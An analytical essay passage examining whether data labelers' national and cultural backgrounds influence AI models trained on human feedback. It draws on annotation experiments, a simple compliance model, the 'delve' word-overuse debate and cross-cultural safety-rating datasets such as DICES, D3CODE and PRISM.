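Röttger and colleagues don't think one approach is better than the other. A researcher who studies what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive ones. They criticize projects that never choose between the two. They reviewed 11 English datasets on hate speech and other abuse, and judged that four leaned towards descriptive labeling, five towards prescriptive, and two fitted neither. One of those two came with 11 criteria for hate speech, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, so labelers had to decide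 for themselves which hashtags were problematic.

The InstructGPT instructions also mix rules with discretion. Ouyang and colleagues defined harm in some detail and told labelers how to weigh it against helpfulness, but they acknowledged that these trade-offs can be hard and asked labelers to use their best judgment. How much discretion that leaves depends on what people do when they have both detailed guidelines and an opinion of their own.

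### Three groups and 200 posts

To test this directly, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20 that differed only in the instructions they received. Every group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
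|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Say whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Say whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, using a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by accident. If two people each call 80% of posts harmless, picking the posts at random, they will still agree on 68% of them. Kappa measures how far a group gets beyond that:

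kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. The descriptive group's figures imply that its members would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance. Their 73.9% is therefore only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement, while the prescriptive group got more than three quarters of the way.

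The guidelines are the obvious explanation for this difference, because the assignment was random. People who would have disagreed about what they found hateful gave nearly the same labels when given detailed rules.

The control group also had a standard to apply, which counted a post as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group, or someone for belonging to one. Its members agreed with each other no more than people who were simply giving their opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views. So if a developer gives labelers only a two-line definition, premise 3 may be roughly true even though the developer thinks of the task as prescriptive.

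The experiment did not compare cultures. All 60 participants lived in the United Kingdom, and the only demographic detail the researchers recorded was gender, with ten men and ten women in each group. The result therefore shows that guidelines can override differences within one country. Differences between countries might be larger or harder to override, or people in different countries might read the guidelines differently.

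The researchers used only posts on which three earlier labelers had split two to one, because they wanted disagreement. On a random sample, people would probably have agreed more often without guidelines, so the guidelines would have had less effect.

### A simple model of compliance

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much of a difference between countries could survive rules like these.

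Compliance, written c, is the share of judgements in which a labeler follows the rubric and not her own view. The rubric's answer, r, is 1 if it classifies an item as harmful and 0 if it classifies it as acceptable. The local rate, v_k, is how often people in country k would call such items harmful if someone asked for their own opinion. Then:

chance of a "harmful" label in country k = c·r + (1 − c)·v_k

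Suppose labelers are rating chatbot jokes about religion. Using only their own judgement, labelers in one country would mark 70% of the jokes as harmful and labelers in another would mark 30%, a gap of 40 points. Under the rubric, all of the jokes count as harmful. If labelers follow the rubric 90% of the time and their own judgement otherwise, those in the stricter country mark 97% as harmful and those in the more relaxed country mark 93%, so the gap shrinks to 4 points.

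The rubric's answer adds the same amount to both countries' rates, so the gap between them is (1 − c) times the original 40 points. If all the jokes had been acceptable under the rubric, the rates would be 7% and 3%, still 4 points apart.

No rubric covers everything, though. Suppose that the rubric doesn't settle a fifth of the items, and that labelers use their own judgement on all of those. The gap is then larger:

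| Compliance where the rubric applies | Gap if the rubric covers every item | Gap if it leaves out a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 points | 40 points |
| 0.5 | 20 points | 24 points |
| 0.9 | 4 points | 11 points |
| 1 | 0 points | 8 points |

In the row for 0.9, about 8 of the 11 points come from the 20% of items that the rubric doesn't cover. Once most labelers follow the rubric most of the time, how much it covers matters more than how often they still deviate from it.

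The prescriptive group in the British experiment offers a rough check on the 0.9 compliance figure. A labeler with compliance of 0.9, whose own views match the rubric on 70% of items, gives the rubric's answer 97% of the time. If two such labelers depart from the rubric independently, they would agree on about 94% of items, close to the 93.7% that Röttger and colleagues measured. Less compliant labelers whose own views were closer to the rubric would produce the same figure, so 0.9 is plausible but not established.

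The model also assumes that people in both countries comply equally, and they may not. Miceli and Posada found in their fieldwork that workers who badly needed the income tended to go along with the client's instructions. Suppose people in two countries hold identical views and would each call 30% of the jokes harmful, but compliance is 0.95 in the poorer country and 0.8 in the richer one. Labelers in the poorer country would mark 96.5% as harmful, against 86% in the richer one. Someone who saw only the labels could easily mistake this for a moral difference.

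How closely labelers follow instructions may also change as they gain experience. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) gave four people 200 sentences from news articles and 12 guidelines for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. The two who labeled the sentences in the usual way reported relying increasingly on their own criteria as the work went on and looking at the guidelines mainly for hard sentences.

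That sounds like falling compliance, but their agreement with each other rose from 0.54 in the first half to 0.62 in the second, on a scale similar to kappa. Perhaps they had learned the guidelines so well that applying them felt like using their own judgement, a possibility Ruggeri and colleagues also raise. With only two people, the rise could be due to chance, but it is still a reason to be careful with labelers' own accounts. Someone who has absorbed a rubric can sincerely say she follows her own judgement while giving the answers the rubric's author would want.

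The other two people in the study recorded which guidelines applied to each sentence instead of assigning labels, and the researchers worked out the labels from those records. The two chose different guidelines in 115 cases, but the resulting label was the same in 66 of them. Two labelers can therefore give the same label for different reasons, and value data normally include only the label. This method took about two and a half times as long, which may help to explain why developers rarely record reasons.

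### Screening against answers fixed in advance

A developer can also reduce disagreement before labeling begins by hiring only people who give the answers it wants. It usually does this with a test whose answer key it has prepared.

Suppose applicants must match the answer key on at least 8 of 10 items. An applicant who uses her own judgement has a 38% chance of passing if it matches the key 70% of the time, and a 0.16% chance if it matches 30% of the time. To hire 20 people, a developer would need about 52 applicants of the first kind or about 12,600 of the second.

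Every country has people who would pass the screening and people who would fail it, so a screened team could still include labelers from Lagos, Dhaka and Manila but lose much of the disagreement between those places.

But applicants can pass without agreeing with the key. A labeler who disagrees with the developer on most questions but follows the rubric nine times out of ten would match the key about 93% of the time and pass with probability 0.97. The test can't distinguish people who share the developer's views from people who are good at applying them. For premise 3, this difference hardly matters on items the rubric covers, because the labels are the same. It matters a great deal on items the rubric leaves out, where a labeler who merely complied can fall back on her own views.

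These calculations suggest that screened labelers should agree with one another more than unscreened ones. In the InstructGPT figures given earlier, however, screened labelers agreed less (72.6%) than unscreened ones (77.3%).

This could have happened for several reasons. OpenAI compared candidates with its researchers, not with one another, and its 75% cut-off was not especially strict. If two people each match a key on 75% of two-way choices, and their mismatches are independent, they agree with each other only 62.5% of the time. The unscreened labelers also came from the same vendors, which may already have filtered their workforces. And OpenAI screened for people who were alert to sensitive content, who may see distinctions that others miss. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the difference, and there is little evidence for any of these guesses.

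People can agree fairly often without having passed a screening test. In earlier work on summarizing texts, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, roughly as often as the contractors did on a broader range of tasks. But these figures can't show whether screening removes moral disagreement, because so few of the InstructGPT prompts raised moral questions.

Other developers have screened differently. In *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lodoen and Orchard (2025) report that Anthropic's researchers looked for labelers who wrote well, expecting them to be good judges too. The researchers reportedly found agreement of 63%, but this figure is second-hand and warrants some caution. Lodoen and Orchard also describe a project by Menick and colleagues that relied on a "super group" of labelers who agreed closely with experts. They write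 that OpenAI selected labelers for agreement with each other, but this doesn't match the InstructGPT paper.

### When the rubric runs out

The best argument for premise 3 comes from the philosophy of law. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. However carefully people draft a rule, its words have a core of settled meaning and an edge where it is unclear whether they apply. Hart called this open texture. An official who turns the toy car away has to make a choice that the rule hasn't settled, and her choice helps determine what the rule forbids.

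Labelers often face cases that their instructions don't settle. For one InstructGPT task, Ouyang and colleagues defined toxic text as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable". Suppose a chatbot addresses a 70-year-old stranger by his first name. Many people in Seattle would find this friendly, while many in Seoul would find it rude. The definition doesn't say which judgement to use, and whoever wrote it may never have considered the question. The labeler has to decide, and if nobody checks her label, her decision is the standard for that item. The argument is that, over tens of thousands of items, labelers end up writing a good part of the standard themselves.

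Röttger and colleagues accept much of this. They say that guidelines inevitably have gaps, which labelers must fill with personal judgement, and that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Closing the gaps wouldn't be enough either, since Sap and colleagues, whom they cite, found that targeted prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not remove it. They therefore recommend a diverse group of labelers even for prescriptive work.

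The compliance model represents open texture as the one-fifth of items that the rubric doesn't cover, and it may well understate the effect. The people who write a rubric cover the disagreements they know about. The cases they miss are likely to include some that seem unproblematic to them but offensive to someone from elsewhere, and countries differ most on these cases. If the local rates on the uncovered items were 90% and 10% instead of 70% and 30%, the overall gap at a compliance of 0.9 would be about 19 points instead of 11.

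But labelers often don't decide the cases that the instructions leave open. A labeler can ask in the chat room, and the answer becomes a rule for everyone. In the most prescriptive datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, experts resolved disagreements between labelers. The InstructGPT labelers could also declare a tie when two answers seemed about equally good, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped tied pairs before training the reward model, so a case that a labeler found too close to call might never be used in training. These procedures apply only to cases that somebody recognises as unclear. The labeler in Seoul may not think to ask, because to her the answer is obviously rude.

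Hart held that an official's ruling, like a football referee's, can be final and still be wrong, so he did not conclude that rules are whatever officials make of them. A labeler who has to use judgement about first names is still not free to mark a soup recipe as toxic.

Because the instructions have an open texture, labelers set part of the standard, and probably an important part. This doesn't show that they follow the values of the place where they live. Showing that would require some sign of the labelers' background in the finished model, and the best-known candidate is the word "delve".

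### The dispute over "delve"

After ChatGPT's release, readers noticed that it used certain words, including "delve", "intricate" and "tapestry", far more than most people do. In April 2024, the journalist Alex Hern wrote in The Guardian that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. He argued that workers in Africa had trained the system with examples in their own English, so it ended up writing slightly like an African. If he was right, labelers changed the model's word choice in a way its developer hadn't asked for.

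People soon began using the word "delve" to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. Paul Graham, an American investor, wrote that an email pitching him a project contained the word, which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school, long before chatbots existed.

Hern's explanation holds only if the word is unusually common where the labelers live, labelers prefer text that contains it, and they prefer it because of where they live. The evidence is weaker for each successive condition.

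Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses and that had become much more frequent in medical abstracts since 2020. They searched for these words in a collection of texts from different national varieties of English and found no variety in which they were especially common. The collection has only about a million words for most varieties, so they could easily have missed a difference in a rare word.

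*AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) used a collection of online news instead. "Delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not among the top users. The phrase's overall frequency stayed around 1.5 to 1.7 per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.7 in 2023.

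Ugwuanyi concludes that the evidence doesn't support Hern, which is fair if the claim is that "delve" belongs to African English. But Hern compared Nigeria with England and the United States, and Nigeria could rank below Malaysia and still rank above both. News English also differs from business English. India is a major source of data labor, so a high frequency there would fit a version of the story in which the labelers were Indian.

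There is also little evidence that African labelers did the kind of work that could have spread the word "delve". The Kenyan workers in Perrigo's report sorted disturbing passages into categories, which has no obvious way of adding "delve" to a chatbot's vocabulary. InstructGPT's labelers did write and rank answers, but of the 19 who answered its survey, only one gave an African nationality, Zimbabwean. OpenAI may have used African writers later without saying so, but the documented cases don't support the theory.

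The second step, that labelers prefer such words, has some support. Juzek and Ward compared a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had only learned to predict text with one that Meta had also trained as a chatbot, partly with human feedback. The chatbot version predicted abstracts written by ChatGPT much better than the plain version did. This suggests that the chatbot training pushed it towards a style like ChatGPT's, but the comparison can't separate the effect of human feedback from that of the rest of the training.

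They also asked about 200 people in India to choose between paired abstracts, one with the overused words and one without, and found no overall preference. When "delve" appeared in an abstract's first sentence, people tended to choose the other abstract. The participants may have read the widespread complaints about ChatGPT, which would make them a poor guide to what labelers preferred in 2022.

For a larger experiment, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, replaced "delve" and the 20 other best-known words in their test items with words that a newer Llama model produced more often after Meta had trained it on human preferences. "Nuanced", for instance, went from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words. They asked 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to choose between two versions of the same scientific abstract, one with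 many such words and one with few. In the 4,039 choices that remained after excluding people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, participants picked the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, even though each participant made up to 20 of them. They also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but the test they report from it compares the average preference with zero instead of with 0.5, the rate expected by chance. Their published figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, which puts 0.524 only 1.5 standard errors above chance, short of the conventional threshold of about 2. The preference may be real, and even a small one could matter if training magnifies it, but this experiment is weaker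 evidence for it than it first appears.

There is almost no evidence that labelers prefer the words chatbots overuse because of where they live. The 2025 experiment had no comparison group from Europe or North America. If people in Ohio would also pick the wordier abstract 52.4% of the time, living in Africa doesn't explain the preference. Juzek and Ward acknowledge this and list age, location, dialect and the task as possible causes. Age could matter because labelers tend to be young, and nearly all of these words were already becoming more common before chatbots. The task could matter because a person skimming two unfamiliar abstracts for a fee may take a word like "nuanced" as a sign of quality wherever she lives, in which case the style of chatbots would be a result of hurried work.

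Some anecdotal evidence also counts against the idea that ChatGPT picked up its English from Nigerians. Ugwuanyi describes a test by the linguist Maria Kuteeva, who asked ChatGPT to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. It produced an exaggerated version that borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language. Another linguist, Christian Mair, noticed that ChatGPT often slips back into American English when a user has asked for British English.

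### Style, values and guesses about the client

Even if someone proved the story about "delve", it would show only that labelers can influence a model's style. Two people who both like the word may disagree about divorce, blasphemy or whether a daughter should obey her parents.

Style is also the easiest thing for labelers to influence. A rubric might say that answers should be clear and not too long, but it is unlikely to mention "delve". Where labelers have no instruction to follow, any preference they share goes straight into the data. Developers pay much closer attention to hate speech, sex, violence and medical advice, and the leaked Surge guidelines ran to 83 pages on such matters. The fact that labelers' taste in words got into the data therefore doesn't show that their moral views did too.

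The story would still show that labelers can influence a model in ways the developer neither intended nor noticed, and the same could happen with any moral question the rubric's writers overlooked. On such questions, González Barman and colleagues have a good case for expecting the make-up of the labeler group to matter.

Manners involve both style and values, since how much respect one owes a stranger is partly a moral question. Rohit Aggarwal, an AI researcher in Utah whom Ugwuanyi quotes, wondered whether ChatGPT's emails were so polite because of Nigerian labelers, as elaborate greetings and expressions of goodwill may be common in Nigerian culture. He offered no evidence, and Ugwuanyi objects to the way he treats Nigerian usage as a quirk that others might want to remove. If researchers found a consistent preference for deferential answers and traced it to labelers in a particular country,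 that would be better evidence for premise 3 than frequent use of the word "delve".

Labels are also an uncertain guide to labelers' values because a labeler who has to use her own judgement may use it to guess what the client would like. A labeler in Lagos, for example, might compare two drafts of an email asking a professor for a reference. One opens with a warm greeting and good wishes for the professor's family, and the other makes the request in the first line. She would send the warm one herself, but she knows that the client is in San Francisco and that her accuracy score affects her pay. So she chooses the blunt one, though the rubric didn't tell her to, and her label records what she thinks Americans like.

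Some instructions all but ask labelers to guess what other people want or think. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to infer what the user who wrote the prompt had wanted. In the toxicity task, labelers were to give a middle score to text that "could be considered toxic by some people", so they had to judge how others would react. Röttger and colleagues seem to have seen the problem, because they told their descriptive group to disregard whether other people would find a post hateful. Without such a reminder, labelers asked for their own judgement can end up estimating other people's.

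Drawing on a theory by Erfani, Ugwuanyi argues that human feedback leads labelers to adopt the system's standard of good English, even when that standard marks their own English as inferior. On this view, the labeler in Lagos would eventually stop noticing that she prefers the warm email. Ugwuanyi presents this as an interpretation and doesn't measure it, although it resembles what may have happened to the two labelers who seemed to absorb their guidelines. He adds that labelers in poorer countries may also influence models by exposing them to more kinds of English.

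In the compliance model, the differences between countries shrink when labelers guess about the client. If labelers guess on half of the items where they would otherwise use their own views, and people in both countries guess alike, the 11-point gap falls to less than 6 points. But a labeler in Manila who has spent years in call centres serving American customers may picture the client differently from a labeler in Nairobi who knows Americans mainly from films. Their labels would then differ by country, even though neither had recorded her own values or those of the people around her.

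An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could show teams in Lagos and Leeds pairs of answers that give the same advice in different styles, and pairs that give opposing advice in the same style. They could ask each labeler which answer she prefers, and then which one she thinks an American company would prefer. If the teams' own preferences differed on the opposing advice, that would suggest their values differ. If the same difference persisted when the teams followed a real rubric, it would be direct evidence for premise 3.

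## Country and culture: what a labeler's location tells us

Premise 2 is that people in different countries hold different values. The inference relies on a narrower version of it, that labelers hired in different countries would judge the same answers differently because of where they come from. The narrower version could be false even if the broad premise is true. Two neighbours in Nairobi may disagree more than the average Kenyan and the average Filipino do, and the people who become labelers may differ from their compatriots in similar ways everywhere.

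### Eight safety datasets

The broadest case that location matters comes from Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They looked for safety datasets that recorded where participants came from as well as details such as age and gender, and only eight of 1,062 candidates qualified.

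They sorted the participants into cultural zones, groups of countries with similar average answers in the World Values Survey. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew these zones on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values, which put personal freedom first. Countries in the same zone can be far apart; the Philippines, for example, is in the Latin American zone with Guatemala. The Bangladeshi nurse in Manila from the earlier example would be placed in Bangladesh's zone if a dataset recorded only her country of birth, but in the Latin American zone if it recorded only where she lives.

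Saakyan and colleagues then used a multilevel model, which separates differences between people from differences between the things they judge:

rating = overall average + effect of the person's zone + the person's own strictness + the item's own severity + remainder

They first fitted the model without the zone. This left some differences in people's strictness unexplained, and the spread of those differences is the unexplained variance between people. If Indians tend to be stricter than Americans, adding the zone explains part of what had looked like personal strictness, and the variance falls.

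| What participants judged | Countries | Fall in unexplained variance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes in AI-generated images | More than ten | 18.4% |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | United States, India | 7.6% |
| Offensiveness of online comments (D3CODE) | 21 | 5.2% |
| Severity of kinds of harmful content | Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, United States, Vietnam | 3.3% |
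| Safety of AI-generated images | Residents of the United Kingdom and United States, born in more than ten countries | 2.6% |
| Hate speech | More than ten, but 97% of participants in one zone | 1.7% (not significant) |
| Participants' own chatbot conversations (PRISM) | More than ten | 1.4% |
| Toxicity of posts | Australia, Singapore, South Africa, United Kingdom, United States | 0.4% (not significant) |

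Adding the zone improved the model's fit in six of the eight datasets and cut the variance by 5.1% on average, about as much as age, gender and ethnicity together (5.3%). The zone also improved predictions in six datasets, though not the same six, when the model already included those demographic details, so where people come from provides information beyond their age, gender and ethnicity.

The average depends heavily on the first row, and without that row it is 3.2%. In that row's dataset, participants from each culture judged a separate set of images, so it's hard to tell whether some participants were stricter or their images were worse.

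Suppose the difference between two equally large zones accounts for 5% of the variance in strictness, and strictness follows a bell curve in each. If you pick one person at random from each zone, the person from the stricter zone will be the stricter of the two about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the zones didn't differ. A developer therefore can't infer much about one labeler from her country. But a small average difference adds up over thousands of labels, so moving a whole project from one zone to another could still change the data.

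Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how often a developer would miss a safety concern by leaving out people from part of the world. They divided the map into four quadrants and called an item culturally sensitive if people in exactly one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe. One example was an angry comment asking when the Roman Catholic Church would wise up. All five participants from traditional, self-expression countries objected to it, but none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did.

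In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were culturally sensitive. In DICES, 130 of 990 conversations were. Of these, 107 seemed unsafe only to the Indian labelers as a group, and 23 only to the American labelers. A developer who hired only Americans would have missed far more of these conversations than one who hired only Indians.

The one-tenth figure may not hold for chatbot answers in general. On most of the graded scales, any rating above the lowest counted as unsafe, so a participant who found a comment slightly offensive counted the same as one who found it vile. The datasets also contain a lot of contentious material. When Saakyan and colleagues required a probability of 70% instead of 50%, the share fell to about 3%.

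Chance can also make an item look culturally sensitive, because the method accepts as few as three ratings from a quadrant. If people in two quadrants held identical views and were evenly split over an item, and three people from each quadrant rated it, the method would call the item culturally sensitive about 22% of the time. Most items had more ratings than that, and most don't split people evenly, so chance doesn't account for the whole result. But some of the 10% probably reflects ordinary disagreement rather than culture.

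### What DICES, D3CODE and PRISM asked people to judge

These studies are evidence about the views that labelers would bring to a job, which are the local rates in the compliance model. None of the studies involved commercial labeling under a developer's rubric. Some questions let participants express more of their own view than others did.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) came closest to a developer's rubric. Participants rated conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The part that compares countries had 93 participants in India and 80 in the United States, before the researchers removed 13 whose work seemed careless. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings on 24 criteria. Participants answered yes, no or unsure to questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of safety policy, such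 as promoting a brand. The researchers chose which kinds of danger to ask about, although participants could also choose "other".

Aroyo and colleagues' main results come from a second set of 350 conversations, which only Americans rated, so the comparison between India and the United States depends on the later reanalysis. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) also reports significant differences in safety ratings of chatbot conversations, both between regions and between labeling platforms. A developer that uses one platform in India and another in Ohio could therefore mistake a difference in recruitment for a difference in culture.

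In the American set, in-house safety experts, who write guidelines for raters, disagreed with the majority of participants on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the expert saw a danger that the majority did not. Although the participants were all from one country, a developer could have got quite different labels by asking the experts instead.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) left more to its participants' judgment. It asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive English-language social media comments were, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". A random half received a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language, which mentioned profanity and insults aimed at a person or group. The other half used their own idea of what is offensive.

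Davani and colleagues had already analysed these ratings in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023). They grouped the countries into eight regions and found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The differences were smaller but still present among people who had the definition. Age, gender and social status, each taken separately, didn't explain the differences.

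These differences are real but modest. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average answer was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 0.80 in Oceania, a gap of about a tenth of the scale. The 40-point gap in the earlier example of jokes about religion was much larger. A gap that large could still occur on a particular topic, because averages over thousands of comments would not show it.

Average ratings alone can't establish whether two groups share the same values. The East Asian and Oceania groups both averaged 0.80, but people in the two regions may have objected to different comments. Participants in China gave unusually low ratings, but more than two thirds of them were between 30 and 50 years old, compared with less than half in every other country. Davani and colleagues say that the low ratings could reflect Chinese norms about language or just the people they happened to recruit.

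Participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they didn't understand about 6% of the comments, while those in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia said so for only 2%. Japanese participants probably didn't understand English comments better than Australians did. Perhaps people in some countries are more reluctant to admit confusion, or think that a paid task calls for an answer. If so, some of their ratings were guesses.

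*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gave participants the most freedom. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose what to talk about, though the researchers encouraged them to raise their values or something controversial in some conversations. They rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

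Participants' preferences depended partly on where they lived. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than in the overall ranking of 21 models, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But Kirk and colleagues also found that rankings based on samples of 100 people varied a lot by chance. The African participants also all came from one country, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a reanalysis of PRISM.

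People from different places also started different conversations. Participants in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. Labelers usually don't choose the prompts, so a labeler in Kenya may have strong views on land inheritance but never see a question about it.

PRISM's slider measures how much someone likes an answer, not how safe they think it is. Saakyan and colleagues list PRISM as a safety dataset with one rating per conversation, so they probably used its separate question about the safety of the answers. Combining their percentages into a single measure of how much moral views differ by country would be a mistake, because some participants judged insults, others judged whether a chatbot followed a policy, and others judged conversations they had started themselves.

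The percentages also can't be ranked by how much freedom participants had, because the datasets differ in other ways. DICES and PRISM had different participants and topics, and everyone in PRISM judged a different conversation. Those differences could be why the zone explained more in DICES, where the researchers set the categories, than in PRISM, where they set almost nothing, even though a rubric should have the opposite effect. Only a randomised comparison like the one inside D3CODE can show what effect an instruction has.

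### Disagreement within countries

In the D3CODE data, Davani and colleagues found that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9%, and differences between regions for 0.7%. Most of the rest came from the comments being rated or remained unexplained. Country and region together therefore account for about 8% of the variance that comes from the labelers.

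Some of the remaining individual variance comes from people who choose high numbers on every scale or click without thinking, rather than from moral disagreement. But participants' answers to a questionnaire about their moral views helped to predict their ratings. People who scored one point above their country's average on the questionnaire's measure of Care, a concern about physical and emotional harm to others, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. People with higher scores on Purity, a concern about bodily and spiritual contamination, also rated comments more offensive, but the difference was smaller.

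The average Care score of a labeler's country did not significantly predict her ratings. This is weak evidence against an influence of national culture, because the data covered thousands of people but only 21 countries. The estimated effect of the country's average, 0.27 points, was larger than that of the labeler's own score but much less certain. The safest conclusion is that a labeler's own moral views predict her ratings more reliably than the typical views in her country.

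People in the same country also want different things from chatbots. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that differed in the values they reflected, including along the two dimensions of the Inglehart-Welzel map. In every country, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. A developer could therefore find people with secular, self-expression preferences in India and people with traditional, survival preferences in France.

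Hiring from many countries may not give a developer the range of values it wants. It could hire one person from each of ten countries and get ten young graduates who agree about most things. If it instead hired ten people from India, including a devout farmer, an atheist lawyer, a retired soldier and others whose views it had asked about, the team might disagree more, even though a table of nationalities would show no diversity.

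*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarises a long-running dispute among survey researchers over how much a person's country tells us about their values. Fischer and Schwartz hold that values vary much more within countries than between them. Akaliyski and colleagues argue that nations are powerful cultural units with more influence than the demographic groups within them. Both sides may be partly right, because a country can have a distinct average even if its people disagree widely.

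Wightman and colleagues' own results also give a reason not to treat nationality as a mere stand-in for schooling and income. They used a survey of about 50,000 people in Europe and Israel to measure how closely each person's answers matched those of language models. A person's country predicted the match about as well as 15 facts about her combined, such as income, education and religion, and using both worked better than using either alone. However, the survey doesn't cover the main labeling countries, and the study predicted how closely people's answers matched the models', not how people label data.

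The map of cultural zones is also less reliable for the countries where many labelers live. Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods, who warn that the World Values Survey's measures of values don't support meaningful comparisons outside rich post-industrial democracies. If people in Kenya and Sweden understand a question differently, the distance between them on the map partly reflects that difference in understanding rather than a difference in values. Saakyan and colleagues accept that the zones are crude, and note that some safety problems appear only in particular regions within a country.

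A study with few people per country can exaggerate national differences. In *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026), people in 12 countries, including India, the Philippines, Nigeria and Uganda, judged whether an AI in a short scenario was showing a fault such as stereotyping or political bias. Majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one of 11 questions, and how strictly people judged the AI didn't follow geography.

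But each majority came from only five people, and a language model had adapted the scenarios to each country. Suppose 60% of people in every country would answer yes to a yes-or-no question. The majority of a random five would then say yes only 68% of the time, and all 12 majorities would agree about 1% of the time. So we should expect samples this small to show disagreement between countries even if there were no national differences.

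### Who becomes a labeler

Labelers are not a random sample of their countries' populations. To get the work, a person usually needs good English, a reliable internet connection and enough schooling to pass the tests. The pay deters many people who have better options, and many others can't work at a screen all day.

In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Joan Kinyua of the Data Labelers Association says that almost all of the young people available for this work in Kenya are well educated, speak very good English and are comfortable with technology, but can't find jobs. This is one advocate's account, but WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* reports similar results from a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers. Their average age was about 27, and most had a bachelor's degree, as did most of the InstructGPT labelers who answered OpenAI's survey.

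Selection like this can make a national difference disappear. Suppose 10% of adults in one country and 50% in another have a degree. In both countries, 70% of graduates and 30% of other adults think a grown daughter should make her own decision about a job in another city. Then 34% of adults in the first country and 50% in the second hold this view, a gap of 16 points. If a developer hires only graduates, 70% of its labelers in each country hold it, and there is no gap.

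Selecting graduates as labelers can also widen the gap between two countries, if their graduates differ more than other people do. Education may not make people everywhere think alike, so whether selection widens or narrows the gap has to be measured for each question.

D3CODE recruited people through an online survey pool and accepted only those who reported reading and writing English well. PRISM recruited English-speaking workers on the platform Prolific. Both papers list this selection as a weakness, but it makes their data useful here, because the participants resemble labelers fairly well even though they represent whole nations poorly. D3CODE's participants still differed by region, so English and internet access don't remove national differences entirely.

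D3CODE's participants were probably more varied than a typical labeling team. Davani and colleagues set out to recruit enough people over 50 in each region, whereas a commercial team may have almost none. Their participants also didn't have to pass a test of whether they agreed with a developer's researchers.

### English-language schooling and colonial history

Many labeling countries were also once ruled by Britain (Kenya, India, Nigeria, Uganda and what is now Bangladesh) or the United States (the Philippines, until 1946). English is still a language of government and higher education in Kenya, India and the Philippines. Of the roughly 18 InstructGPT labelers who gave a nationality, about 14 came from the United States or a country that it or Britain once ruled.

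A labeler in Nairobi and one in Manila may both have spent years writing English essays for teachers who rewarded a similar style. They may also have learned at school what sounds polite or reasonable to an American or British reader. This plausibly makes their labels more alike, but the evidence is indirect and mixed.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Cultural zone explained the least, 0.4%, in the dataset that covered the United Kingdom and four former British colonies. In D3CODE, the sub-Saharan participants came from Nigeria and Ghana, both former British colonies, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the Indian group.

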